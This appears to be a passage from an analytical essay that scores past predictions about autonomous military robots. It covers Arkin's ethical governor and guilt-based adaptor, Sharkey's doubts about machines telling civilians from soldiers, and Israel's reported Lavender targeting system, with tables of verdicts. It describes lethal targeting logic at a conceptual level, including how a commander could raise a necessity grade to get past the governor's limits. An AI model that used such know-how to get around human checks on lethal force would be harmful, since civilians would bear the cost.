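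| Drones complement newer fighters in air combat | Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005 | 2025–2030 | Fielding | Not yet due |
| A modular, more autonomous drone follows the Reaper | Air Force Flight Plan, 2009 | 2020 | Fielding | False |
| Artificial intelligence lets aircraft make lawful combat decisions without human input | Air Force Flight Plan, 2009 | 2047 | Demonstration | Not yet due |

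The Army Science Board and National Research Council statements are forecasts, although the committee's four dates were conditional. The roadmap and Flight Plan statements about new aircraft are partly targets, because the people who wrote them had some power over whether the aircraft were built, so missing those targets is weaker evidence of poor foresight.

The forecasts for the four robots from 2002 are more directly comparable, because one committee dated all of them by the same method. The forecasts were less accurate for the more autonomous robots. The date for the remotely driven robot was nearly right, the follower was late, and the two that would act by themselves have not appeared. The forecasts for the more autonomous robots also looked further ahead, with the range running from three years to 23, so four cases can't show whether autonomy or the length of the forecast contributed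 more to the errors.

A frequently repeated forecast is missing from the table because its date is uncertain. In 2010, *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy*, a Common Dreams column, said the US Joint Forces Command expected autonomous robots to be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. The column did not give the title or year of the command's report. If the 20 years began in 2010, the forecast is not due until 2030. Other versions put the date at about 2025, which would make the forecast false, because the robots and drones in common use in Ukraine still depend on human operators. The column also overstated the autonomy of SWORDS, an armed robot that soldiers controlled remotely, by describing it as firing at any target it "chooses".

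### Who expected law or policy to set the pace

Most of the forecasters scored here predicted what machines would be able to do, rather than what people would let them do. Douglas and colleagues identified sensors and software as the obstacles to autonomous vehicles. The National Research Council wanted the Army to put perception first, and wrote that robots able to adapt to a changing battlefield were "far from reality". It gave less weight to rules, but it expected doctrine, rules of engagement and the local commander to affect how much autonomy a robot needed. It also said that any robot with lethal weapons would need a reliable way for people to interrupt it.

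In 2009, Air Force planners wrote that a machine could receive authority to make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for mistakes. They urged leaders to begin soon so that policy would guide the technology instead of following it. They also thought that some missions, such as nuclear strikes, might become technically feasible before adequate safeguards existed. They advised the Air Force to keep crewed aircraft, partly in case leaders lacked the political will to use autonomous strikes.

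Seven years later Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having crews physically fly each Predator and Reaper "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to supervise a fleet of small drones that would operate largely by themselves, but he said a human would still make the decisions about airstrikes. He gave no date for either change, so his statements are too vague to score, although his view of airstrikes fits the public record so far. In Iran in 2026, software proposed targets quickly, but American officers still approved them.

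Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons, came about three years after the Flight Plan. Yet there is no public evidence that an uncrewed American combat aircraft has attacked a target it chose itself. The Flight Plan was right that permission was a separate problem, but a written policy did not settle it. Officials still have to trust a particular weapon enough to approve it, and the Flight Plan predicted that this trust would grow only in small steps.

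The main obstacle to autonomy seems to differ between air and land. Software can already fly a fighter through a mock dogfight, but the Air Force says a person will authorize any use of weapons by its new jets, so policy is at least part of what limits autonomy in the air. On the ground, machines still can't drive and fight as the 2002 committee specified, so a change in policy alone would not have produced the Wingman or the Hunter-Killer.

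## Ronald Arkin's claim that robots would fight more ethically than soldiers

From 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He designed software for that purpose with money from the US Army. He never said when robots would reach this standard, and by December 2026 no public evidence could confirm or refute the claim.

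In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that he did not expect robots to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but was convinced that they could behave more ethically than soldiers. A robot that sometimes killed civilians unlawfully could therefore meet his standard if soldiers in the same situation would have done so more often.

He also limited where the claim applied. In notes written shortly before his 2009 book came out and published in The World (2013), he expected robots to work beside soldiers on specialized jobs, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He intended them for "total war scenarios", not for places with many civilians. This limit weakens the case for the project, because a robot that stays away from civilians can't save many of them. It also fits poorly with clearing buildings, where civilians often shelter.

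### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin gave the same reasons, with small changes, in most of his writing on the subject:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Engineers can give it sensors that suit a battlefield better than human senses do, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Engineers can build it without the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgment.
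- It need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to an existing belief. Arkin thought this had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster, before it fires.
- In a team with soldiers, it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, which might deter some of them.

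Several of these advantages don't require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is also out of danger and so is free to wait. An unarmed robot with a camera could report war crimes. Arkin replied that distance carries its own moral risk. He warned that crews in Nevada flying drones over Afghanistan could become numb to killing, and cited reports that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths there.

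Arkin's arguments about emotion and stress apply only if the machine makes the decision, but a machine can misjudge a target without being afraid or angry. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were running largely automatically. Combining more sources also does not correct an error in one of them. Maven combines many sources, yet it reportedly recommended the school at Minab as a target because of one outdated entry.

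### What soldiers and marines in Iraq reported

Arkin's case depended as much on how badly soldiers behave as on how well robots might. His main evidence was an Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Harben (2007) reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the team worked in Iraq between August and October 2006, and that commanders there had asked it to study ethics to help improve training. The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

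About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behavior. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

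The Army read the results more favorably. In its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and credited leadership and training. That cannot have been true of everyone, because about one in ten reported mistreating noncombatants or their property.

The survey is weak evidence for comparing soldiers with armed robots. Its questions covered kicks and broken property, not unlawful killings, and it did not record how often troops had the chance to misbehave, so it gives no rate of unlawful attacks to compare with a robot's. Arkin also cited a study of Vietnam veterans, but its figures combined men who had taken part in atrocities with men who had only seen them. He concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in combat. That conclusion is stronger than the survey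 supports, since about 90% of respondents reported no mistreatment.

One of Arkin's other sources supports the opposite conclusion. He cited the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who wrote that only 15% of a group of 400 men fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Later historians have doubted Marshall's figures. If the figures are even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a robot built without emotions would lack that restraint.

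### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin's best-known design is the ethical governor, a software component that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a version that allows an attack only after a series of checks:

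1. A person must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack must serve a military need.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, it can move to get a better view, but it may not fire.
3. The software turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
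4. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If even one prohibition applies, the robot holds fire.
5. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none applies, the robot holds fire.
6. Finally, it estimates the harm to civilians and their property. If every available way of attacking would do too much harm for the importance of the target, the robot holds fire.

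The robot therefore never attacks just because it is allowed to. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, Arkin said "its not going to do it electively". He started by assuming that the robot could not fire at all, then added a few clear situations in which its orders required it to.

The last check requires the most calculation. The prototype begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. For each one, it draws circles around the expected point of impact to show where the weapon could damage buildings, kill fighters and kill civilians, and counts what lies inside them. It discards any release point that would break a prohibition and keeps the remaining one that would do the least harm. If even that one would do too much harm, it tries a less effective weapon.

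The amount of harm the robot may cause to civilians or their property depends on the target's military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. The robot may cause no harm at grade 1, low harm at grade 2, medium harm at grades 3 and 4, and high harm at grade 5. Arkin's group made up these limits and the weapons data to show that the method could work.

### A funeral and a convoy

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone patrols a route with orders to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside marked kill zones. The drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones, and its controller proposes an attack.

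The governor determines that it has identified the soldiers, that they are in the kill zone and that they are near the cemetery, which the designers had classed as a cultural landmark. A prohibition in its memory applies whenever identified soldiers are near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander. It does not go on to check the obligations or estimate civilian harm, and the presence of mourners does not affect the decision.

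In another scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The drone has orders to attack convoys, so its software looks for a point at which to release a 500-pound bomb. It rejects one point because the bomb would damage the hospital. It then finds another that would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and the drone is permitted to attack.

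The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. In the simulator's invented data, a Hellfire could kill civilians within 20 feet of the impact but had only a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy. The bomb's figures were 2,000 feet and 90%. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but the software did not evaluate one because it stops at the most effective weapon whose harm falls within the limit. It minimizes civilian deaths for that weapon without checking whether another weapon on board would kill fewer civilians.

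Both tests showed that the logic worked when the simulator supplied correct facts, such as who was an enemy and where the hospital stood. Arkin and his colleagues said they were assuming that robots would one day be able to identify targets accurately, and acknowledged that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations. The tests are therefore good evidence that software can apply a rule such as "do not attack near a cemetery", but not that a robot would recognize a cemetery, a mourner or a surrendering soldier.

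### The problems that Arkin called daunting

Arkin ended his 2007 technical report by saying it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. He listed four daunting problems, and Schneier reprinted the list in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* in January 2008. The 2010 article adds a fifth problem, telling combatants from noncombatants better than people can.

Programmers can easily code a list of protected buildings or the edges of a kill zone, but the rule on proportionality is much harder to code. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the law gives no scale for comparing the two. Arkin's five grades provided a scale, but its values were invented. Language models can now read legal rules and apply them to a described case, which may remove the need to write every rule as a formula. There is no public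 evidence that any armed force relies on a language model to decide whether an attack is lawful.

Engineers have partly solved the problem of keeping a robot's behavior within limits when a clock, a map or a simple sensor can check them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires weapons that keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop and ask. Enforcing a limit such as "never attack the wounded" is still an open problem, because the robot has to recognize that someone is wounded before it can obey.

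**Superior discrimination.** In Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009), Arkin conceded that no technology could yet tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers could, but he saw no fundamental barrier to it. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey disagreed. This is the most important of the five problems for Arkin's claim because every later check depends on it. By 2026 software could recognize many vehicles and help steer drones into them, but no public test had shown that it was better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians in combat.

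**Adaptation after a violation.** Arkin's group built a second prototype, the ethical adaptor, which keeps a running score that the group called guilt, though the robot has no feelings. The score rises when an attack does more harm than predicted or when people criticize the robot. As it rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. They stay disabled until people have reviewed the mission.

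In a test, a simulated drone predicted no civilian harm from a bomb that killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With the weights the group had chosen, the deaths added 2 points of guilt, while the errors in predicting casualties and damage added 50 and 25. The software multiplied the total of 77 by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, giving about 58 points before subtracting the robot's threshold. At 100 points the drone would have lost all its weapons. The group called these weights arbitrary, but with any weights the design questionably assigns less guilt for the same deaths when the mission is more important.

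No armed force is known to use anything like the adaptor. To work, it would need prompt and honest reports of the harm done, like those from the ground troops who discovered the two deaths in the test.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) described a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission. Arkin's wider design also covered disputes between the robot and its operator during a mission. According to *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, the software would explain to the operator why the robot refused to fire. Two people would have to approve any override, and military lawyers would receive a message about it.

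US policy now makes the people who authorize and operate autonomous weapons responsible for using them lawfully, but there is no well-known case in which a court has tried someone for an unlawful attack by such a weapon. Human approval may not be enough to ensure accountability either, since the United States has still not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike.

### No known use and no comparison

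Arkin's project received about $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier Pentagon grants. He told Communications of the ACM that the amount might reflect how enthusiastic the Pentagon was, and that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in their work. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin said he had completed all of the project's goals, but the results were designs, a survey and prototypes in a simulator. Five years later he was still urging Army scientists to take up the problem, according to the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* (2014).

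By December 2026, no armed force was known to have fielded an ethical governor. Some forces keep lists of sites that must not be attacked, and US planners were already using software to estimate blast damage during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These tools do parts of the governor's job, but they inform the people who plan attacks, whereas the governor would have blocked a weapon from firing.

There are also no public data comparing civilian harm from autonomous attacks with harm from similar attacks by people. A comparison would need the number of attacks of each kind, the civilians killed in each, and enough detail to match the circumstances. Armed forces rarely publish any of this, and autonomous attacks on people are too rare and too poorly documented to provide it. A fair study would also need the right human baseline. Arkin compared robots with frightened soldiers on the ground, but in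 Ukraine the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone is often a pilot watching a screen from a safer place.

Robots that behaved better than soldiers might still not satisfy the public. In an online survey that Arkin's project ran in 2007, 66% of participants wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The sample was not representative. A typical participant was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, and such a group would probably be lenient toward them.

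### Scoring the claim in parts

Arkin gave no date for his central claim in his interviews. In an October 2007 interview carried by HistoryNet, he said he believed robots could show better ethical judgment than soldiers, and added, "I'm not talking 2008—I'm talking in the future." The same article suggests that autonomous robot soldiers could enter service by the 2030s, but that estimate is the magazine's and covers only when they would arrive. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), Arkin called "ultimately" the key word in his claim. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Unravels the Ethics of Killer Robots* (2015) links to a profile containing the prediction that robots would pick their own targets "within a few decades, perhaps sooner", apparently in the journalist's words.

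Arkin's most specific statement about timing was that the robots were for "the so-called war after next". He evidently meant only that they were a long way off. Taken literally, that war may already have happened, because the United States has since fought in Libya, against the Islamic State and in Iran.

Arkin also made two smaller predictions with time frames. In 2007 he wrote that his group would develop the design in test scenarios over the next two years, and it did. In his notes for The World, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to use the results in the near future, which was also correct if "near future" means about ten years.

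| Statement | Date named | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group will develop its design in test scenarios | 2009 | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Nobody will use the results in the near future | About 2019* | Fielding | True by the date |
| Autonomous robots will be used in war | None | Fielding | Partly true |
| Robots can combine more information than a person, and faster, before firing | None | Demonstration | Partly true |
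| Robots could monitor soldiers and report violations | None | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| Robots can obey the laws of war better than soldiers | None | Demonstration | Not yet due |

The asterisk marks a date that depends on how one reads the wording. Arkin's forecast about use in war holds for defensive guns and radar-hunting munitions, which were already in service when he made it, but the evidence that machines have hunted people in war is disputed. His statement about information holds for targeting support such as Maven, but not for a robot that then decides whether to fire.

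Arkin's central claim is that robots "can" do better than soldiers, so a single demonstration would confirm it. Robots would have to outperform soldiers in a realistic trial where both faced the same situations. Arkin gave no date, so failure so far cannot refute the claim, and it could remain "not yet due" indefinitely. He deserves credit for presenting it as a research hypothesis and for naming the missing technology, but not yet for a correct prediction.

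### Commanders who do not want restraint

Arkin's comparison assumes that the people in charge want the robots to obey the law. Jeff Ubois, who interviewed Arkin for Fondazione Bassetti, pointed out that users would be tempted to switch off the limits on the robots' behavior. Arkin replied that a commander can also order soldiers to do something unethical. He said that deliberately removing the limits and sending the robot out would be a war crime with a clear line of responsibility, so he was "less concerned about that".

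Arkin took the problem more seriously in his 2009 list of arguments against armed robots, which included the risks that "immoral, irresponsible, or reckless individuals" would control the overrides and that the military would use ethical research to justify other aims. Notifying lawyers and requiring two people to approve an override were partly meant to deter abuse.

These safeguards work only if someone is willing to prosecute, and Arkin's own evidence gives reason to doubt that. He cited accounts of commanders in Vietnam who regarded the laws of war as unnecessary, and of servicemen of all ranks who were untroubled by most unlawful killing. He also listed reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocide, punishment and military advantage, and argued that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But these are often deliberate policies, which a government could write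 into a robot's orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but a robot would do so only if its owners had left the governor in place.

A commander might not even need an override. Raising a target's military necessity grade from 2 to 5 would allow high civilian harm instead of low, and the governor would still report the attack as permissible. Arkin's design could therefore restrain a force that wants to obey the law but makes mistakes under pressure, though it offers much less protection against a force that does not want to obey it.

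Arkin did not want armies to field these weapons on the basis of his hypothesis. He told Ubois that he was "not averse" to an international ban, though he did not expect one soon. After the Pentagon issued its 2012 directive and campaigners called for a ban, he argued instead for a moratorium to give researchers time to find out whether robots could reduce civilian deaths. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), he wrote that the moratorium should last until the weapons are "shown to be safe and effective". He thought states should ban them if they could not reduce civilian harm.

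States have adopted neither a moratorium nor a ban. Arkin's proposal leaves open how anyone could show that the weapons are safe enough to release, since tests outside war can't reproduce everything that might mislead a soldier or a sensor. An armed force could test a governor without letting it fire by running it alongside human decisions and later comparing its outputs with what investigators found on the ground. But the force would have to investigate its own attacks thoroughly and publish the results.

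## Noel Sharkey's claim that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians

Arkin's ethical governor could apply the laws of war only if other software had already identified who was a civilian. From 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued that no software could do this. Sometimes he said that machines could not do it yet, sometimes that they would not for decades, and in 2012 that they might never. The first claim was true when he made it, and the others are still open. He also doubted that machines could recognize ordinary objects, and was soon proved wrong.

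### Cannot now, cannot soon, perhaps never

Sharkey's earliest statements were about the machines of the day. In an August 2007 newspaper article, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he called them "not bright enough to be called stupid". Sharkey (2008), in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, wrote that "no computational system can discriminate between combatants and innocents in a close-contact encounter". He also said in 2008, in Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, "I can see no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us," which could refer to current machines or to future ones as well. But he wanted a ban only until robots could comply with the laws of war, so he presumably thought they might one day.

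He then began to put a time frame on his prediction. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) compared the robots of the next 25 years to the BLU-108, a sensor-fused munition that finds hot objects such as vehicles. He wrote that they would be, at best, machines that "sense a target but cannot discriminate innocent from combatant". He cited his own 2008 article for this, so the 25 years end in about 2033. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) repeated the limit without changing the date.

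In August 2009 Sharkey gave a longer estimate, that technology able to tell friend from foe reliably was at least 50 years away, according to Palmer's BBC report *Call for debate on killer robots* (2009). TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* has the same figure. Both reporters paraphrased him, and telling friend from foe is not quite the same task as telling fighters from civilians.

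Sharkey made his fullest statement of the claim three years later, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He thought machines might achieve "limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances within 50 years. He suspected that matching human soldiers "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would be enough. In a footnote he allowed that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

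Sharkey gave three reasons. Robots' sensors could not tell fighters from civilians, particularly when the fighters wore no uniform. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to put into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And robots lacked the common sense to interpret situations such as children forced to carry empty rifles, or insurgents burying their dead.

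The argument about definitions now looks the weakest of the three. Programs that learn from examples can recognize a cat or a tank without a written definition of either. But someone still has to choose the examples and label them correctly, which is difficult when people disagree about who counts as a fighter.

### Weapons that would arrive anyway

Sharkey warned that armies would use autonomous weapons before the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), he expected them to arrive piecemeal and with little warning. A news report from August 2009, copied in the forum thread *Skynet Is Getting Closer Everyday*, quoted him as saying that machines that decide whom to kill were "just around the corner". In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he said that the danger of giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill was already "here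 today".

Sharkey's only statement with a usable deadline dates from February 2013, when he said autonomous weapons would be available "within the decade", according to a news report reproduced by a blog, The Mound of Sound (2013). By his own account, one was already available, since he had described the radar-hunting Harpy as autonomous. If he meant weapons that hunt people or vehicles, the forecast depends on the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout, whose makers had advertised such abilities by 2023. He predicted only that the weapons would be available, so the forecast came true by its date even without proof that anyone used them that way in war, though this verdict relies on claims by companies with an interest in the weapons.

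### Detecting a person

Telling lawful targets from everyone else involves several tasks, and detecting a person is the easiest. Sharkey accepted in 2009 that a robot's sensors might be able to identify something as human. *Killer robots*, an article from about 2013 in the Irish newspaper Phoblacht, attributes a much stronger claim to him, that robots still could not tell humans from vehicles. That was wrong at the time, because Volvo had been selling cars that braked for pedestrians since 2010. The newspaper may have misreported him, since the claim contradicts his own papers.

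Detection is still far from perfect. In 2022, US insurance researchers found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians hit about a quarter fewer of them than cars without it, but that the benefit disappeared on unlit roads at night. This shows how much the systems' performance depends on conditions, although the study measured crashes avoided rather than people detected.

Enemies also try to hide. Sharkey often pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. In a DARPA test that became public in 2023, eight US Marines all got past a detection system that engineers had trained on Marines walking normally. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. But failing to detect a hidden soldier is a less serious error for a weapon than mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

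### Recognizing a vehicle or a weapon

According to Scientific American, computers in 2008 could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Programs learned to do this within a few years. In a yearly contest to label photographs from 1,000 categories, the winning program of 2012 included the right label among its five guesses for about 85% of the photographs. The 2015 winner did so for more than 96%, slightly better than a person who tried the same test.

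Military images are harder, and Maven identified objects in them less accurately than human analysts did. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that had learned to spot a missile from one angle. On images from another sensor at a steeper angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its own accuracy estimate was 90%. Ukrainian forces nevertheless use automatic target recognition routinely, even though camouflage defeats much of it.

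In 2006 John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed to "let machines target other machines" and leave people to target people, which would require robots to recognize weapons. Sharkey replied in *Killing Made Easy* that in most circumstances a robot could not hit a weapon without also hitting its user, or even tell weapons from other objects. He imagined a robot shooting a little girl because she pointed her ice cream at it. He was right about the users, since a drone that destroys an occupied tank usually endangers its crew. He was too pessimistic about large vehicles, which software can often recognize. There is no public evidence that any weapon can reliably identify small handheld objects in combat.

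### Judging status: the Lavender system

The third task is to judge whether a person is a fighter, a civilian, or a fighter who is wounded or surrendering. The best-documented attempt to use software for part of this task is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose claims Fortune (2024) could not verify. The Guardian ran a similar account, but SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the newspaper had spoken to the same sources, so this is not independent confirmation.

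By the officers' account, the process had five steps:

1. Analysts gave the software data about known militants. The data also included some civil defense workers, who are normally civilians.
2. The software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, according to how many of the militants' characteristics each person shared.
3. People with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.
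4. An officer reviewed each name, often for about 20 seconds, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.
5. Other software signaled when the person was at home, and the air force bombed the house.

The army knew that the list was wrong about 10% of the time, according to the passage of Abraham's article reprinted by Longreads (2024). About two weeks into the war, officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, and the army then approved the system for wide use. If the sample was typical, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with no real link to a militant group.

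An accuracy of 90% is much better than guessing. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters in a population of some 2.3 million, so picking names at random would have identified a fighter only about 1% of the time. But the officers checked only whether each person in the sample was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran a police force and a civil administration. The check did not establish whether the law allowed an attack on that person, and the officers had only the army's own intelligence to compare against. Some errors came from a shared name or a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

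Phone records and similar data also can't show that a man has just been wounded or has put down his gun, so Lavender tested only part of the task of judging a person's status. It avoided the problem Sharkey raised about battlefield sensors by using intelligence gathered over months. A robot meeting a stranger in a street would not have that intelligence.

### What the Israeli army disputes

The Israeli army (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The IDF later called it "completely false" that such tools choose targets autonomously or that it used them for unlawful strikes.

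The first denial is hard to accept as it stands, because in February 2023 a colonel in Israeli signals intelligence told a Tel Aviv conference how his unit had ranked people by their similarity to known militants to find new ones. The directive on independent examination may well exist, but it does not show what officers did in the first weeks of the war. One officer told reporters that they did not go through the targets "one by one".

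Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly compatible, because in both a person approves the target. It argues that Lavender could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every name. One officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 18 years at an hour each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

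Lavender was targeting support, not an autonomous weapon, because a person formally decided on each attack. It still bears on Sharkey's claim, which was about what machines can judge, whoever has the authority to fire. Checking only that a target is male does almost nothing to confirm that he is a fighter, since most men in Gaza were not. If the officers' account is right, the software's score and the cutoff people chose largely determined who counted as a militant. If analysts investigated each name, as the army maintains, the final list would be weaker evidence of what the software could judge.

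### Soldiers also misjudge status

Arkin would object that a 10% error rate means little without the error rate of human soldiers. Sharkey's strongest claim was that machines may never distinguish civilians from combatants as well as soldiers do, so testing it requires the same comparison. He often said that the task was "hard enough for soldiers".

Sharkey's own papers contain examples of people choosing the wrong targets. In 2002 the crew of a CIA Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people who, according to later reports, were collecting scrap metal. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put names on an American assassination list to settle family quarrels or erase gambling debts. Soldiers also fail at the part of the task that Lavender could not attempt. In December 2023, Israeli troops in Gaza shot dead three Israeli hostages who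 had come out shirtless with a white flag.

One officer who had used Lavender made almost exactly Arkin's argument when he said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a grieving soldier, according to the news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He may have been right, but individual cases of terrible human error don't show how often people make such mistakes, and nobody has published an error rate for the lists that Israeli analysts used to compile by hand, or for soldiers' split-second decisions in a comparable setting.

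A machine could have a lower error rate than human analysts and still lead an army to kill far more civilians, because it produces so many more targets. If analysts named 500 people and were wrong about a fifth of them, they would make 100 mistakes. A program that named 37,000 and was wrong about a tenth would make 3,700.

### Weighing civilian harm against military gain

In his 2012 paper, Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm, and he accepted that US software called "bugsplat" already helped with this. If a target stood near a school with 200 children, such software might find a bomb that would kill 50 children instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. He told the BBC in 2009, "There's no objective calculus of proportionality, it's just a decision that people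 make."

The reports from Gaza fit this division. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The army replied that it followed the rules on proportionality. Software can compare an estimate of civilian deaths with a limit of 20, but in this account people had dealt with the hard problem of choosing the limit.

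No one has published an error rate for this task. Without an agreed scale for such trade-offs, a test could show only whether a machine agrees with experienced commanders or lawyers.

### Scoring the tasks separately

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a paraphrase or on an interested party's word.

| Task | Sharkey's claim | Period covered | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Robots still cannot tell humans from vehicles | About 2013 | Demonstration | False* |
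| Recognizing a vehicle or weapon | Robots mostly cannot tell weapons from other objects, or hit a weapon without its user | None given | Demonstration | Partly true |
| Judging status | No system can do it in close contact | 2008 | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Judging status | Robots in war will not be able to do it for 25 years | To about 2033 | Fielding | Not yet due |
| Judging status | Reliably telling friend from foe is at least 50 years away | To 2059 | Demonstration | Not yet due* |
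| Judging status | Matching humans "may be" intractable | None given | Demonstration | Too vague to score |
| Weighing harm against gain | No software can make a robot proportional | 2009 | Demonstration | True by the date |
| Weighing harm against gain | It requires human judgment | None given | Demonstration | Not yet due |
| None (arrival of the weapons) | Autonomous weapons will be available within the decade | To 2023 | Offered for use | True by the date* |

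Lavender does not disprove Sharkey's 25-year claim, because it was not a robot weapon, it assessed only part of a person's status, and its accuracy was reported without a human figure for comparison. Its reported 10% error rate does not prove him right either, since soldiers might do worse.

Sharkey said in about 2009 that he and Arkin had bet a pint of beer on whether machines would be able to tell soldiers from civilians within 25 years. By his account, Arkin expected that they would, and Sharkey thought this too optimistic. To settle the bet in 2034, they would need to agree on a test. A fair test would show the same people, including some who were wounded or surrendering, to both soldiers and machines and count the mistakes each made.

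## What the founders of machine ethics expected and what language models did

Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about whether a machine could establish facts such as who is a civilian. The founders of machine ethics worked mainly on the next step, how a machine that has the facts should decide what to do. They foresaw that engineers could write moral rules into software, or that machines could learn right from wrong by experience. Large language models learned from human writing, and companies then shaped their behavior with written principles, which doesn't exactly match either route. The models can discuss almost any moral question, often well, but their actions do not always match their answers.

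Machine ethics was a small field when these expectations formed. Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, at the end of 2008. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, the book cited roughly 450 sources, only about 100 of which dealt with the field's main questions. Wallach later described the book at the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization in New York, as "an early attempt to map what was the new field". Lin and colleagues drew heavily on the book for the chapter on programming morality in their 2008 study for the Navy.

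### Top-down and bottom-up

In the top-down approach, an engineer chooses an ethical theory, works out what a computer would need to apply it, and builds the software. Arkin's ethical governor, which encodes prohibitions and obligations, is a top-down design.

Lin and colleagues expected trouble with every theory they considered. A robot that follows rules has to recognize when a rule applies. If its rule is to prevent harm to people, it must distinguish a medic holding a knife over a fallen fighter from an attacker. Rules can also conflict, and a robot can follow all of them and still cause a disaster. A utilitarian robot, which would choose the action with the best overall consequences, avoids conflicts between rules but has to predict those consequences, and it might not finish calculating in time to act. Lin and colleagues thought a robot could perhaps manage with rough estimates, as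 people do.

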